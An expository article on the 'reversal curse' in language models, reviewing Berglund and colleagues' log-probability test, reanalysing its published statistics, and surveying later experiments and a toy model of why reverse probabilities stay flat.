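# The log-probability test of the reversal curse

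## The claim and the two ways of testing it

The reversal curse is a failure of generalization in language models. A model trained on a fact in one order, "A is B", can often supply B when given A, but does not supply A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and demonstrated it with fictitious people, such as Daphne Barrington, director of the fictitious "A Journey Through Time". They gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, extra training on sentences that put the name before the description. The model could then produce the right description from a name about half the time, but it never produced the right name from a description.

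Their definition covers wrong answers and also says that, given the description, the model's likelihood for the correct name is no higher than for a random name. In symbols, P(n | d) is not higher than P(n′ | d), where d is the description, n the correct name and n′ a name picked at random. The conference version of *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024) keeps both parts, with the first woman in space as its example. Later writers often use the term more loosely. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a failure to retrieve a fact in reverse order, without mentioning random names. A model can fail to retrieve a name and still have some faint link from the description to it, and only the stricter claim rules out such a link.

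### Predicting a name, token by token

GPT-3 is an autoregressive language model, which means it predicts each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable, and fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller set of texts. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name therefore trains the model to produce the description after the name. To answer the reverse question, the model must produce the name after the description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the forward sentence does not directly reinforce that prediction. The sentence might still reinforce it indirectly, and researchers can look for that effect in the model's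 probabilities.

Names usually span several tokens, so their probabilities are tiny, and researchers work with the natural logarithm instead. In a made-up example, a model given the prompt "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is" assigns "Daphne" a probability of 0.001, then assigns "Barrington" a probability of 0.02 after "Daphne". The full name has probability 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, and its log-probability is −6.91 − 3.91 = −10.82. A wrong name with half that probability has a log-probability of −11.51. A log-probability nearer zero means a more probable name. The gap of 0.69 here means the first name is twice as probable as the second, and a gap of 1 would mean it was about 2.7 times as probable.

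### Experiment 1

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate pairs of names and descriptions, with each description meant to fit exactly one person. They divided the pairs at random into three subsets of 30 facts. In one subset the name always comes first, as with Barrington. In another the description comes first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third subset states each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers never tested the model on these facts, but included them in case it needed evidence that facts in this synthetic corpus can appear in both orders.

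Each fact has 30 paraphrases for each order in which it appears, because several of the same authors had found in earlier work that paraphrases help a model generalize. The paraphrases of a one-order fact all keep its order. This gives 3,600 documents, with 900 in each of the one-order subsets and 1,800 in the two-order subset. Every document is a short sentence about a single celebrity. For testing, the researchers held back ten more paraphrases of each one-order fact, 600 in total, so that the model could not succeed by reciting a training sentence. The test prompts are either questions or unfinished sentences, such as one that opens with "Hailed as", gives the description and leaves the model to supply the name.

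In the exact-match test the model generates its answer at temperature zero, which means it takes the most probable token at every step. The answer counts only if it equals the correct one. These are the results for GPT-3-175B, the largest model in the experiment, averaged over prompts and fine-tuning runs:

| Order in training | Forward direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
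| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is a better result than it looks, because exact match is a stricter test for a description, where one different word is enough to fail, than for a name.

The reverse scores barely changed when the researchers varied the training. They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the much smaller GPT-3-350M. Fine-tuning Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, gave the same result. In a separate experiment, they replaced names and descriptions with questions and answers. Llama-1 models got up to 88% of held-out pairs right in the order that matched training but at most 5% in the reverse order, roughly what a model would score by giving plausible answers at random. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of five did not help.

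The researchers also questioned GPT-4, without fine-tuning, about 1,000 real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not see in which orders GPT-4's training text mentioned parent and celebrity. It also includes no comparison with random names.

### What a wrong answer can hide

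A model can score zero on exact match even if it has learned some association. In the made-up example above, the correct name is twice as probable as the wrong one but still has only a 1 in 50,000 chance, so a model that always picks the most probable token would never print it.

The accuracy test in Experiment 1 could miss an increase in the correct name's probability. The fine-tuning set includes sixty names that follow descriptions, in the description-first and two-order subsets. A prompt that gives a description and stops where a name should come could easily elicit one of these, and the model would be marked correct only if "Daphne Barrington" were more probable than all of them. Berglund and colleagues compare the reverse score with that of a model that outputs random names from the description-first subset. Such a model would score zero on name-first facts even if the correct name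 had become somewhat more probable.

Models often rank the right answer high without giving it. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B put the correct answer first for only 17.2% of questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, but had it among the top five candidates for 57.9%. A model might answer "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington state while giving "Olympia" a high probability. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) argue against judging a model by one generated answer, because the answer can change with the wording of the question or the method of generation, and because the most probable token at one step can lead away from the most probable full answer. They propose scoring many correct and incorrect answers and counting how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one.

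*The Reversal Curse* uses a simpler, earlier version of the same idea, and only on the name-first facts. Berglund and colleagues give the model the description, then compare the log-probability of the correct name with that of a baseline, which is a wrong name from the fine-tuning set. Some comparison is necessary because training on thirty sentences about Barrington may make her name more probable after any prompt. A co-author raised this problem about a blog post that seemed to show successful reversal with Tom Cruise's name, since the model might just have become more likely to output "Tom Cruise". If the description favors the correct name even slightly, that name should have a higher log-probability than the baseline on average, even when every generated answer is wrong.

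Berglund and colleagues detected no such difference at any of the four model sizes they tested. This null result doesn't prove that the difference is zero, but it is much stronger evidence for the reversal curse than a series of wrong answers.

The log-probability test also measures only how likely the model is to write an answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of three models, and it ranked answers better than any score based on token probabilities, with an average relative improvement of 40%. So a model's weights could in principle store an association that doesn't affect its output probabilities.

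### Why the reverse probability should rise

A reverse probability that stays flat after training counts as a failure only if a good learner would have raised it. Berglund and colleagues begin with the logical point that if Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany, then the ninth Chancellor of Germany was Olaf Scholz. They concede that this is a simplification, because language models learn to predict what people write, which is not always what is true. A model might therefore have made the inference and still not express it when prompted.

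Their better argument is statistical. People vary the order in which they mention things, often within a single document. A text that introduces Scholz as the ninth Chancellor may well continue with "As the ninth Chancellor of Germany, Olaf Scholz led a coalition." So if a body of text states a fact in one order, it is more likely to contain the reverse of that fact than a reversed sentence with a random name and description. A model that learned this pattern in its original training could apply it to new facts. After training on sentences with Barrington's name first, it would give that name a higher probability after the description. They call this meta-learning, meaning that a model learns from old examples how to learn from new ones, and they conclude that autoregressive models are not good at it in this respect.

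Many readers objected that "A is B" often cannot be reversed. One commenter on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, defended the models' behavior as proper caution, because "Socrates is a man" puts Socrates in a group, and group membership is not reversible. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter Portia made the same complaint under *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues that reproduces the paper's introduction. Portia argued that grammar alone does not reveal whether a relation is reversible. On this view, a model that cannot yet tell the cases apart may do well not to reverse anything. In the same thread, the writer Gwern described going through ten recent tweets containing "A is B" and finding ten different meanings of "is", most of them irreversible.

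Owain Evans, who managed the project, replied to Portia that even on this account the probability of A should rise when the prompt is "Who is B?", and that it had not risen at all. This seems right, since even a one-in-ten chance that a given "is" states an identity should make Barrington more likely than a random name. Another author added that a link from B back to A is useful even for relations that plainly do not reverse. For example, if A mothered B, then B probably knows A. Other Language Log commenters noticed that the invented facts are also less ambiguous than the objection would require, since "the composer of" a named work refers to one person.

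A LessWrong commenter called Dweomite raised a more careful version of the objection. "A is B" may be some evidence for "B is A", but the absence of "B is A" from the training text is evidence against it, and Dweomite questioned why the balance should favor the reversal. This has some force in Experiment 1, where each name-first fact occurs thirty times in one order and never in the other. But the likelihood test starts from a prompt that already contains the description. The rarity of such sentences affects how often a model should expect that prompt, but it is little evidence about which name should follow. Barrington's name never follows a description in the training text, but neither do the names of the other name-first celebrities, so its absence is no reason to give them the same probability as her.

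The most direct evidence against the objection comes from a control in which Berglund and colleagues stated a fact in one order in the prompt and immediately asked for it in the other. For a name-first fact, the prompt gave the sentence, asked who fits the description and supplied the opening words of an answer. GPT-3 models got between 96.67% and 100% of these right. They can evidently handle the question, reverse the statement and produce the name when the fact is in the prompt, so a general inability to reverse these statements did not cause the zeros in Experiment 1. The control does not test what fine-tuning on a forward sentence leaves in the weights, which the log-probability test examines.

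## The log-probability comparison and its statistical strength

An appendix to *The Reversal Curse* describes the log-probability test. For each of the thirty name-first facts, the researchers used ten held-out prompts that give the description and stop where a name should come. One prompt places the description between "This article was written by" and "who goes by the name of". The researchers recorded the log-probability of the correct name after each prompt and averaged the ten values. They then did the same for a wrong name picked at random.

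For fact number i, the difference between the two averages is

D_i = (1/10) × Σ_j [ log P(n_i | p_ij) − log P(n′_i | p_ij) ]

where n_i is the correct name, n′_i is the wrong name and p_ij is the jth of the ten prompts. A positive D_i means that the model favors the correct name.

### Two statistical tests

Even if the model had learned nothing in the reverse direction, the average of the thirty differences would not be exactly zero, because some names are more common than others. A paired t-test accounts for this. It takes the difference between the two values for each fact and divides the average difference by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of facts to another. This ratio is used to calculate a p-value, the probability of an average at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. Researchers conventionally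 call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

The second test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, ignores the pairing and compares the two sets of thirty values. It measures the largest gap, at any log-probability, between the share of correct names that fall below that value and the share of wrong names that do. Unlike the t-test, it can detect a difference in spread when the averages are the same.

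Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using the settings that had worked best in their trials on the smallest. They trained each size three times with different seeds, which fix the random choices made in training, and ran a pair of tests for each of the twelve runs. The table gives their published averages and p-values. The differences and the last column are calculated from those rounded figures. The last column shows the largest advantage for the correct name that each run's results do not rule out.

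| Model | Correct name | Wrong name | Difference | p, t-test | p, K–S test | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | −10.69 | −10.54 | −0.15 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 2.4 times |
| 350M | −10.71 | −10.28 | −0.43 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 2.2 times |
| 350M | −11.12 | −10.15 | −0.97 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 1.4 times |
| 1.3B | −10.31 | −9.32 | −0.99 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.3 times |
| 1.3B | −9.93 | −9.65 | −0.28 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 2.4 times |
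| 1.3B | −11.43 | −10.98 | −0.45 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 2.0 times |
| 6.7B | −10.41 | −9.61 | −0.80 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.8 times |
| 6.7B | −10.56 | −10.00 | −0.56 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 1.8 times |
| 6.7B | −10.20 | −9.26 | −0.94 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 1.1 times |
| 175B | −10.47 | −10.28 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 4.1 times |
| 175B | −19.49 | −18.79 | −0.70 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 12 times |
| 175B | −10.87 | −11.15 | +0.28 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 4.1 times |

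No run reaches significance on either test. The lowest t-test p-value is 0.07, in the third 6.7B run, where the model assigns higher log-probability to the wrong names on average. The lowest Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value, 0.14, corresponds to a gap of nine facts out of thirty between the two sets, and p below 0.05 would require a gap of eleven. Results do not improve consistently with model size. The average difference is about −0.5 at 350M, −0.6 at 1.3B, −0.8 at 6.7B and −0.2 at 175B.

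The second 175B run gave both sets of names far lower probabilities than any other run did, around one in 300 million for the correct names. The difference between the two sets is also much noisier in this run.

### Eleven negative differences out of twelve

The correct name is less probable than the wrong one in eleven of the twelve runs. Its log-probability is lower by about 0.5 on average over all twelve, which makes it roughly 60% as probable. This looks like more than chance, because twelve fair coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as eleven to one only about 0.6% of the time. A reader could conclude that fine-tuning on a fact makes its reverse less likely.

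But that calculation, known as a sign test, assumes that the twelve runs are independent. They aren't, because they all use the same thirty facts and prompts, and they may also use the same randomly chosen wrong names. If those wrong names happened to be a little more common in English than the correct ones, every model would tend to give them higher probability, and training more models would reproduce the same bias.

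The twelve differences have a standard deviation of about 0.4, while the standard error within a typical run is nearly 0.6. The differences would normally vary more than this if the runs were independent. This is only suggestive with twelve runs, but it is consistent with the runs sharing much of their error.

For the same reason, pooling the runs does not make the test twelve times as informative. It is safer to treat them as close to a single measurement, with a difference of −0.5 and a standard error of nearly 0.6. Because the difference is smaller than one standard error, it is not good evidence that the model disfavors the correct name, and the correct name could still have a true advantage of just under twofold.

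### How large an effect the test could have missed

A p-value of 0.77 can result from a precisely measured difference close to zero or from a measurement too noisy to show much. The published figures roughly show which, because the standard error can be calculated from the difference and its p-value.

In the first 350M run, the difference is −10.69 − (−10.54) = −0.15. With thirty pairs, p = 0.77 puts this difference about 0.295 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.15 / 0.295, or about 0.51. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, extends 2.05 standard errors to each side, from −1.19 to +0.89. The upper end corresponds to a factor of e^0.89, or about 2.4, in probability.

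The first run is therefore compatible with the correct name being up to 2.4 times as probable as a wrong one. Rounding in the published figures could put this limit anywhere from about 2.2 to 2.7. A run this noisy would give a significant result four times out of five only if the correct name were truly a little over four times as probable as a wrong one. If a model had learned a weak link from description to name that doubled the name's probability, this test would probably not have detected it.

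Reliable recall would need a much larger effect. The wrong names in this run have an average log-probability of −10.54, or about one chance in 38,000. Raising a name from that level to an even chance would make it about 19,000 times as probable. That is an increase of 9.8 in log-probability, or about 19 standard errors. Even a tenfold increase in probability would be more than four standard errors and would almost certainly have shown up.

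Caution could explain the result only if the models gave the reversal of a new fact almost no weight, which weakens the objection that they were right to be cautious about reversing. If a model gave the reversal even one chance in a thousand, the correct name would have a probability of at least about 0.001 after its description, nearly forty times that of a typical wrong name. The test had ample power to detect an effect of that size.

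The test is least precise for the largest model, where a reader might most expect some reversal. The upper limit on the advantage is at least fourfold in all three 175B runs, and about twelvefold in the odd one, but no more than 2.4-fold in any other run. The flat result across model sizes is therefore good evidence that larger models do not gain reliable recall, but poor evidence about whether a slight association appears at 175B.

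Averages can also obscure learning that is confined to a few facts. If the model had fully learned three of the thirty facts and nothing about the rest, the average difference would rise by only about 1. The extra variation among facts would also raise the standard error, so the t-test would probably not reach significance, and three facts in thirty would be too few for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to reach it either. The exact-match test would detect this kind of learning, since a model that had fully learned three facts would score about 10% on the reverse questions, and GPT-3-175B scored 0.0%. The remaining possibility is a weak association, spread over many facts or confined to a few, which both the log-probability and exact-match tests could miss.

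### The choice of wrong names

Most of the noise probably comes from comparing different names. The standard error in the first run implies that D_i has a standard deviation of about 2.8 across facts, which corresponds to a factor of 16 in probability. A common first name with an ordinary surname can easily be that much more probable than a rare combination, whatever description comes before it.

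Training can also make a name likelier after every prompt or only after its own description, and only the second is learning the reverse. Writing the general part of a name's log-probability as g(n) and the part due to a particular description as a(n, d), the quantity that the test measures is

D = [ g(n) − g(n′) ] + [ a(n, d) − a(n′, d) ]

The second bracket is the one of interest. The first averages to zero only if the correct and wrong names are equally common and the model was trained comparably on both.

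The models would not have had comparable training on a wrong name from outside the fine-tuning set. Berglund and colleagues trained them on the full text of each document, including the opening part that some fine-tuning setups leave out of the training signal, so the models learned to produce Barrington's name itself, usually at or near the start of a sentence.

*The Reversal Curse* takes its wrong names from the fine-tuning set, which avoids the mistake of using names from outside it, but does not specify which of the set's three subsets they came from. The choice of subset matters a lot because sixty of the names follow descriptions in training, so the model has practice at producing them in the position that the test examines. Coda-Forno and colleagues later found that accuracy on reversed questions depends on this kind of training, in which the name to be recalled is itself a prediction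 target. Using such names as the baseline would bias the comparison against the correct name and could hide a real association.

The published averages suggest that few of the wrong names were of this kind. As a rough guide, suppose the model spread its probability evenly over the sixty names after a description. Each name would have a log-probability of about −4.1, more than 6 above the values in the table. If the researchers had drawn wrong names from the whole fine-tuning set, about twenty of the thirty would have come from this group, and the average log-probability would have been around 4 higher for the wrong names than for the correct ones. The published difference is about 0.5. A real model would spread its probability less evenly, but the spread would have to be very uneven to reduce the difference from 4 to 0.5.

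The thirty could still include a few such names. On the same assumption, two or three would produce the whole average gap of 0.5. Correcting for that would raise the first run's upper limit from 2.4 to about 4, still far below the increase that recall requires.

The simplest fair design would use only the thirty name-first names and shuffle them among the descriptions, so that each name serves once as the correct answer and once as a wrong one. Differences in how common the names are would then cancel exactly in the average. Scoring all thirty names after all thirty descriptions would be better still, because the average over 29 wrong pairings for each name would be much less noisy than a single random draw.

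### Keeping the name and shuffling the descriptions

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the probability the model gave to the same name after its own description and after descriptions taken at random from other training examples. Anything that makes the name more common in general affects both measurements equally, so a difference between them would suggest a link between the name and its description.

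They ran this check on Llama-7B with prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a short sequence of vectors placed in front of the text. These vectors act as a prompt but need not correspond to real words. The researchers trained them on a single fact, the one about Daphne Barrington, for 50 passes through the data, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. They tested on ten rewordings in the original order, ten in reverse order, and ten reversed examples with the same name but the wrong descriptions.

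The researchers measured loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. Loss was low on new wordings of the fact in its original order, so the training had worked. On the reversed examples, loss was nearly the same whether the description was right or wrong, and the researchers concluded that the model had built no association from the description to the name.

This comparison is cleaner but rests on much less evidence. The ten seeds show that the result does not depend on one lucky or unlucky training run, but they all test the same fact. Prompt tuning is also an unusual way to learn a fact, since everything the model learns has to fit into a few vectors, so a null result there may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. The result is more striking because the researchers started the vectors from variations of a sentence stating the fact. The model therefore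 began with something close to the fact in its prompt, which should, if anything, have helped, since GPT-3 models easily reverse facts given in the prompt.

### The range of models and facts

The comparison with random names covers only GPT-3. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama models, but the evidence for those consists of wrong answers and the one-fact check.

The log-probability comparison also covers only the name-first facts. For the description-first facts, the matching test would give the model a name and compare the log-probabilities of the correct description and a wrong one. Berglund and colleagues report only exact-match accuracy there. A likelihood test would have been most useful in that direction, because exact match is so strict with descriptions. A model could have learned a good deal about Uriah Hawthorne and still failed to reproduce the words "the composer of 'Abyssal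 Melodies'" exactly.

Thirty facts is a small sample for names that vary this much. Four times as many would have halved the standard error. In a separate experiment with a dataset enlarged from about 3,000 examples to 40,000, the models still failed to reverse the facts.

Finally, the facts were synthetic and were introduced through fine-tuning, which Berglund and colleagues chose over training a model from scratch because of the cost. Ordinary training data mentions a real person in many contexts, alongside other facts about them, and its writers had no reason to keep the name first. Thirty short paraphrases about an invented director provide much less variety, so a weak association might form in ordinary training but not in this fine-tuning.

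## Later experiments that repeated or altered the test

The closest later repetition of the log-probability test uses the same invented celebrities and a newer model. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 documents about two sets of people. In the first set, the name always came before the description. In the second, the name came first in some documents and last in others. The researchers then gave the model a description from the first set and compared the likelihoods of the correct name and three wrong names picked at random. As in the 2023 test, the prompt contained only the description and did not list the names.

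Before fine-tuning, the model scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Afterwards it scored almost zero. When the researchers put the whole training set in the prompt instead, Gemini got nearly every reversal right.

### Why a score below chance is weak evidence

A score this far below chance is weaker evidence of a missing association than the null result from 2023. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always ranked names it had been trained to produce as completions above other names, whatever the description. Only the second set's names had followed descriptions in training. The correct name always came from the first set, so the model answered wrongly whenever any of the three wrong names came from the second.

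Suppose half of the possible wrong names had followed descriptions in training. All three wrong names would lack that practice only one time in eight. A model that guessed in those cases and got the rest wrong would score about 3%. A model that had learned every reversal well enough to beat the unpracticed names, but not the practiced ones, would still score only 12.5%.

By the rough estimate for GPT-3 in the previous section, a name that has followed descriptions in training has an advantage of more than 6 in log-probability, or about four hundredfold. The right description could make Barrington's name a hundred times as probable, and it would still be less probable than a wrong name with this advantage. The 2023 test was much more sensitive because few of its wrong names seem to have had this advantage. Drawing all the wrong names from the first set would have made the Gemini test similarly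 sensitive.

### Reversals within a larger body of facts

Lampinen and colleagues got a different result with facts that support one another. They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that the model could not rely on facts from its pretraining. They turned the hierarchy into 2,200 short Wikipedia-style articles. For example, if gruds (dogs) are described in an article as a type of abmes (mammals), the reverse is that abmes include gruds. Each wrong answer had the same relation to something else in the dataset, so it was hard to rule out from the wording alone. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemini chose the correct reversal more often than chance.

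Training on one order can make the other order more probable, but the model may not have reversed anything. The researchers describe a model that has read "birds include eagles" and must choose "eagles are a type of bird". If the articles also mention that eagles have wings, the model can connect eagles with birds through the wings. Ordinary text about real people often allows this kind of indirect connection, but the celebrity data does not, because each document is one sentence about one person.

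Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this explanation more directly. They used a simplified version of the hierarchy and separated reversals that a model could infer from other facts from those it could reach only by inverting a statement. They also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning helped a lot with the first kind of reversal. On the second kind, the model did much worse than it did with the training documents in its prompt.

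### Practicing the names without descriptions

Chaudhry and colleagues also returned to the celebrity data and tried to remove the cause of Gemini 1.5 Flash's below-chance performance. Half of the 120 names in their dataset never followed a description. They added 120 training examples, each with a request for a name but no description, and an answer picked at random from all 120 names. This gave the model some practice in producing the names that otherwise appeared only before their descriptions.

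Plain fine-tuning still failed completely, even when the researchers allowed up to 16 attempts per question and sampled at temperature 1, which lets a model give a different answer each time. This is a little surprising, because a model picking at random among the 120 names would get at least one of 16 attempts right on about one question in eight. The fine-tuned model probably kept giving names that had followed descriptions in training. If so, the added examples reduced the handicap without removing it, and a weak association could still have gone undetected.

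The model that reasoned before answering did better. To train it, the researchers gave another Gemini model the correct answers and had it write example reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. They tested the trained model on thirty name-first people whose names had never been the answer to a description at any stage of training. It got some of the reversals right, and more with repeated attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt remained low, and putting the facts in context worked best.

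In one published example, the reasoning model was given the description of a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It brought up Cassidy Hammond and recalled that Hammond was an architect. It went through more than twenty people in this way before it reached Dominic Mullins and recalled that he was the diver. At each step, the model started from a name and recalled the description, the order it had learned in training, so it never had to get from the description to the name directly.

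This method fails if the correct name never comes up, or if the model misremembers a description. In the same example, it credits one mystery series to two different people and doesn't notice. (Some slips of this kind may be imitation, since the researchers' instructions for the example reasoning called for deliberate mistakes followed by corrections.)

A correct answer reached this way is therefore no evidence against the 2023 null result. Chaudhry and colleagues scored sampled answers and did not compare log-probabilities. To repeat the original test on a reasoning model, researchers would have to measure the name's log-probability before the model wrote any reasoning, because the reasoning may include the name.

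Two other experiments from 2026 found the same failure after ordinary fine-tuning. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, on celebrity data that stated some facts in both orders, to teach it that such statements are reversible. The model still scored near 0% on the reverse of the remaining facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues, in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, also got near-zero success from a one-billion-parameter model, but the rate rose to 50% when they added sentences that map a name to itself.

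One such sentence, "The name of Alice is Alice", makes Alice's name a prediction target without mentioning her husband. Another of their examples, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", reveals more because it mentions him. The improvement suggests that the failure depends on what else is in the training text and is not a fixed property of autoregressive models. But both teams report accuracy, which could miss a small increase in the correct name's probability.

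### Four names in the prompt

The main challenge to the 2023 result at the time came from an experiment that listed the candidate names in the prompt. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open chat models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families on the name-first and description-first facts, then tested them with open-ended questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. All the options came from the same subset as the fact being tested, so the models had seen the wrong names in the same kind of training as the correct one.

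The table gives the range of scores across the six models, with each score averaged over three training runs. The score for an open question is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response.

| Order in training | Open question, name given | Open question, description given | Four options, name given | Four options, description given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 91.5–97.4% | 0.3–3.9% | 65.3–74.7% | 64.8–78.3% |
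| Description first | 4.9–11.1% | 84.6–94.2% | 24.2–28.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

After name-first training, the models almost never produced the right name when asked an open-ended question, but they chose it from four options between 64.8% and 78.3% of the time. They were about as accurate when choosing the right description for a name. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models learn that the name and the description belong together, and that the reversal curse is more likely a "backward recall deficiency".

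This is compatible with the null result, because listing the names changes the task. Once Barrington's name is in the prompt, the model can recall her description in the forward direction and compare it with the one in the question. Bayes' rule shows why forward knowledge is enough:

P(n | d) ∝ P(n) × P(d | n)

Forward training teaches the model P(d | n), the probability of the description given the name. A researcher with a list of equally likely candidates could find Barrington by computing this probability for each name and choosing the name with the highest value. So the weights contain the information needed to answer the reverse question. The log-probability test measures only whether the model uses any of that information when it predicts what follows the description.

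The description-first results also suggest that the models worked from the names. These models could usually name Uriah Hawthorne when asked an open question about his symphony, but they did little better than chance when choosing him from a list. This makes sense if they started from each listed name and tried to recall a description, which description-first training never taught them to do.

Lin and colleagues checked this by having four of the models write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. When the question described a name-first person, the recalled fact had a name as its subject 82.1% to 97.4% of the time. One Llama-2 model had been trained on the Hawthorne fact with the description first. It wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, had composed the symphony, and chose him. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three did not improve the multiple-choice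 scores on description-first facts.

A simpler explanation is that the models picked whichever name had appeared alongside the description in training. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that it can't fully explain the results, because names and descriptions appear together just as much in the description-first facts, where the models failed.

When choosing among four names, Lampinen's Gemini scored almost zero, while Lin's models scored around 70%. The experiments differ in whether the prompt listed the names and whether the wrong names had an unfair advantage. The 2023 test helps separate the effects of these two differences, because its prompt did not list the names and apparently few of its wrong names had the advantage. It found no preference for the correct name, so the list in the prompt probably explains most of the success in Lin's experiment.

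### The Tom Cruise test

In an earlier challenge, *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (2023), Mayne described fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on invented facts about Tom Cruise, including a book that Cruise never wrote, and getting Cruise's name as the answer when the question was reversed. Mayne thought the original researchers were wrong to split each sentence into a prompt and a completion, so he trained on whole sentences instead.

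The original researchers had also trained on whole sentences, and one of them replied that Mayne's model might just have become more likely to output Cruise's name after any prompt. Asking the fine-tuned model about a different invented book would be a simple check. If it still answered "Tom Cruise", it would have learned to say the name without connecting it to a particular book.

One reader reported that Mayne's method worked for Cruise but not for Uriah Hawthorne. This fits the Gemini results, in which practice at producing a name made a large difference. GPT-3.5's original training data must have included many descriptions followed by Cruise's name but none followed by Hawthorne's.

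### Training from scratch and Wikipedia text

In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li also found the failure in models they trained from scratch on invented biographies. In *The Factorization Curse* (2024), Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues repeated part of that work with 10,000 fictional people. Their autoregressive model gave the right birth date for every name but never the right name for a birth date.

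The researchers got scores above zero with real text. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia passages, Mistral 7B answered 21% of forward questions correctly and 5.2% of backward ones, which ask for whichever item the passage mentions first. But its backward score was about the same when fine-tuning began, so the passages probably taught it little in that direction. The researchers suggest that Mistral's earlier training text stated some of the facts in the other order.

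### Newer models and the authors' later view

The original test compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name after the same description. Nobody appears to have repeated it on a model released in 2025 or 2026. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) uses a similar calculation to compare GPT-2 with a new architecture. In questions about fathers and sons, it subtracts the log-probability of a wrong name from that of the correct one. But the prompt states the relationship and contains both names, so this measures whether a model can reverse a relationship given in context, not one it learned in training.

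The 2023 abstract of *The Reversal Curse* called the finding "a basic failure of logical deduction". The 2024 abstract softens this description by dropping that phrase and adding that models can deduce the reverse when the fact is in context, but it keeps the claim about random names.

In the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) still calls the reversal curse "a fundamental limitation" of autoregressive models in reasoning that they don't write out. Evans credits Allen-Zhu and Li, and a team led by Roger Grosse, as co-discoverers. Evans groups the reversal curse paper with other early work on weaker models and recommends this work mainly for its experimental designs and concepts.

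Evans points to recent experiments in which newer models combine two or three separately learned facts without writing out the steps, something GPT-3 was much worse at. Those models might also form a slight link from a description back to a name, which the accuracy tests on Gemini and Gemma would probably have missed.

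## Theory and training evidence on why the reverse probability stays flat

A forward sentence gives a model no direct training in the reverse prediction, and in a simple enough model it gives no indirect training either. Consider a model that is just a table of scores. Each row is an item the model can read, each column is an item it can predict next, and W_ij is the score for output j after input i. The model turns a row of scores into probabilities:

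P(j | i) = exp(W_ij) / Σ_k exp(W_ik)

Suppose there are only four items, the names Barrington and Mullins and the descriptions "director" and "diver". All scores start at zero, so every item has a probability of 25% after every input. Now train the model on one fact, that Barrington is the director, with the name first. The loss is −log P(director | Barrington), and gradient descent changes each score in Barrington's row by

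ΔW = η × (target − P)

where η is the learning rate, P is the current probability of that output, and the target is 1 for "director" and 0 for everything else. With η = 1, the first step produces these scores:

| Input | Barrington | Mullins | Director | Diver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Mullins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Director | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

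The probability of "director" after Barrington's name rises from 25% to 48%, and approaches 100% with further training steps. The scores in the "director" row stay at zero however long training lasts, because the loss does not depend on them. Given "director", the model still assigns 25% to Barrington and 25% to Mullins, so the log-probability difference between the right name and the wrong one is zero.

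### What shared weights change

A real language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates all its scores with the same weights instead of storing a separate score for every pair. A training step that raises one score therefore shifts many others, possibly including the reverse one. The toy result doesn't automatically carry over, so a theory of the reversal curse has to show that the effect on the reverse score is small.

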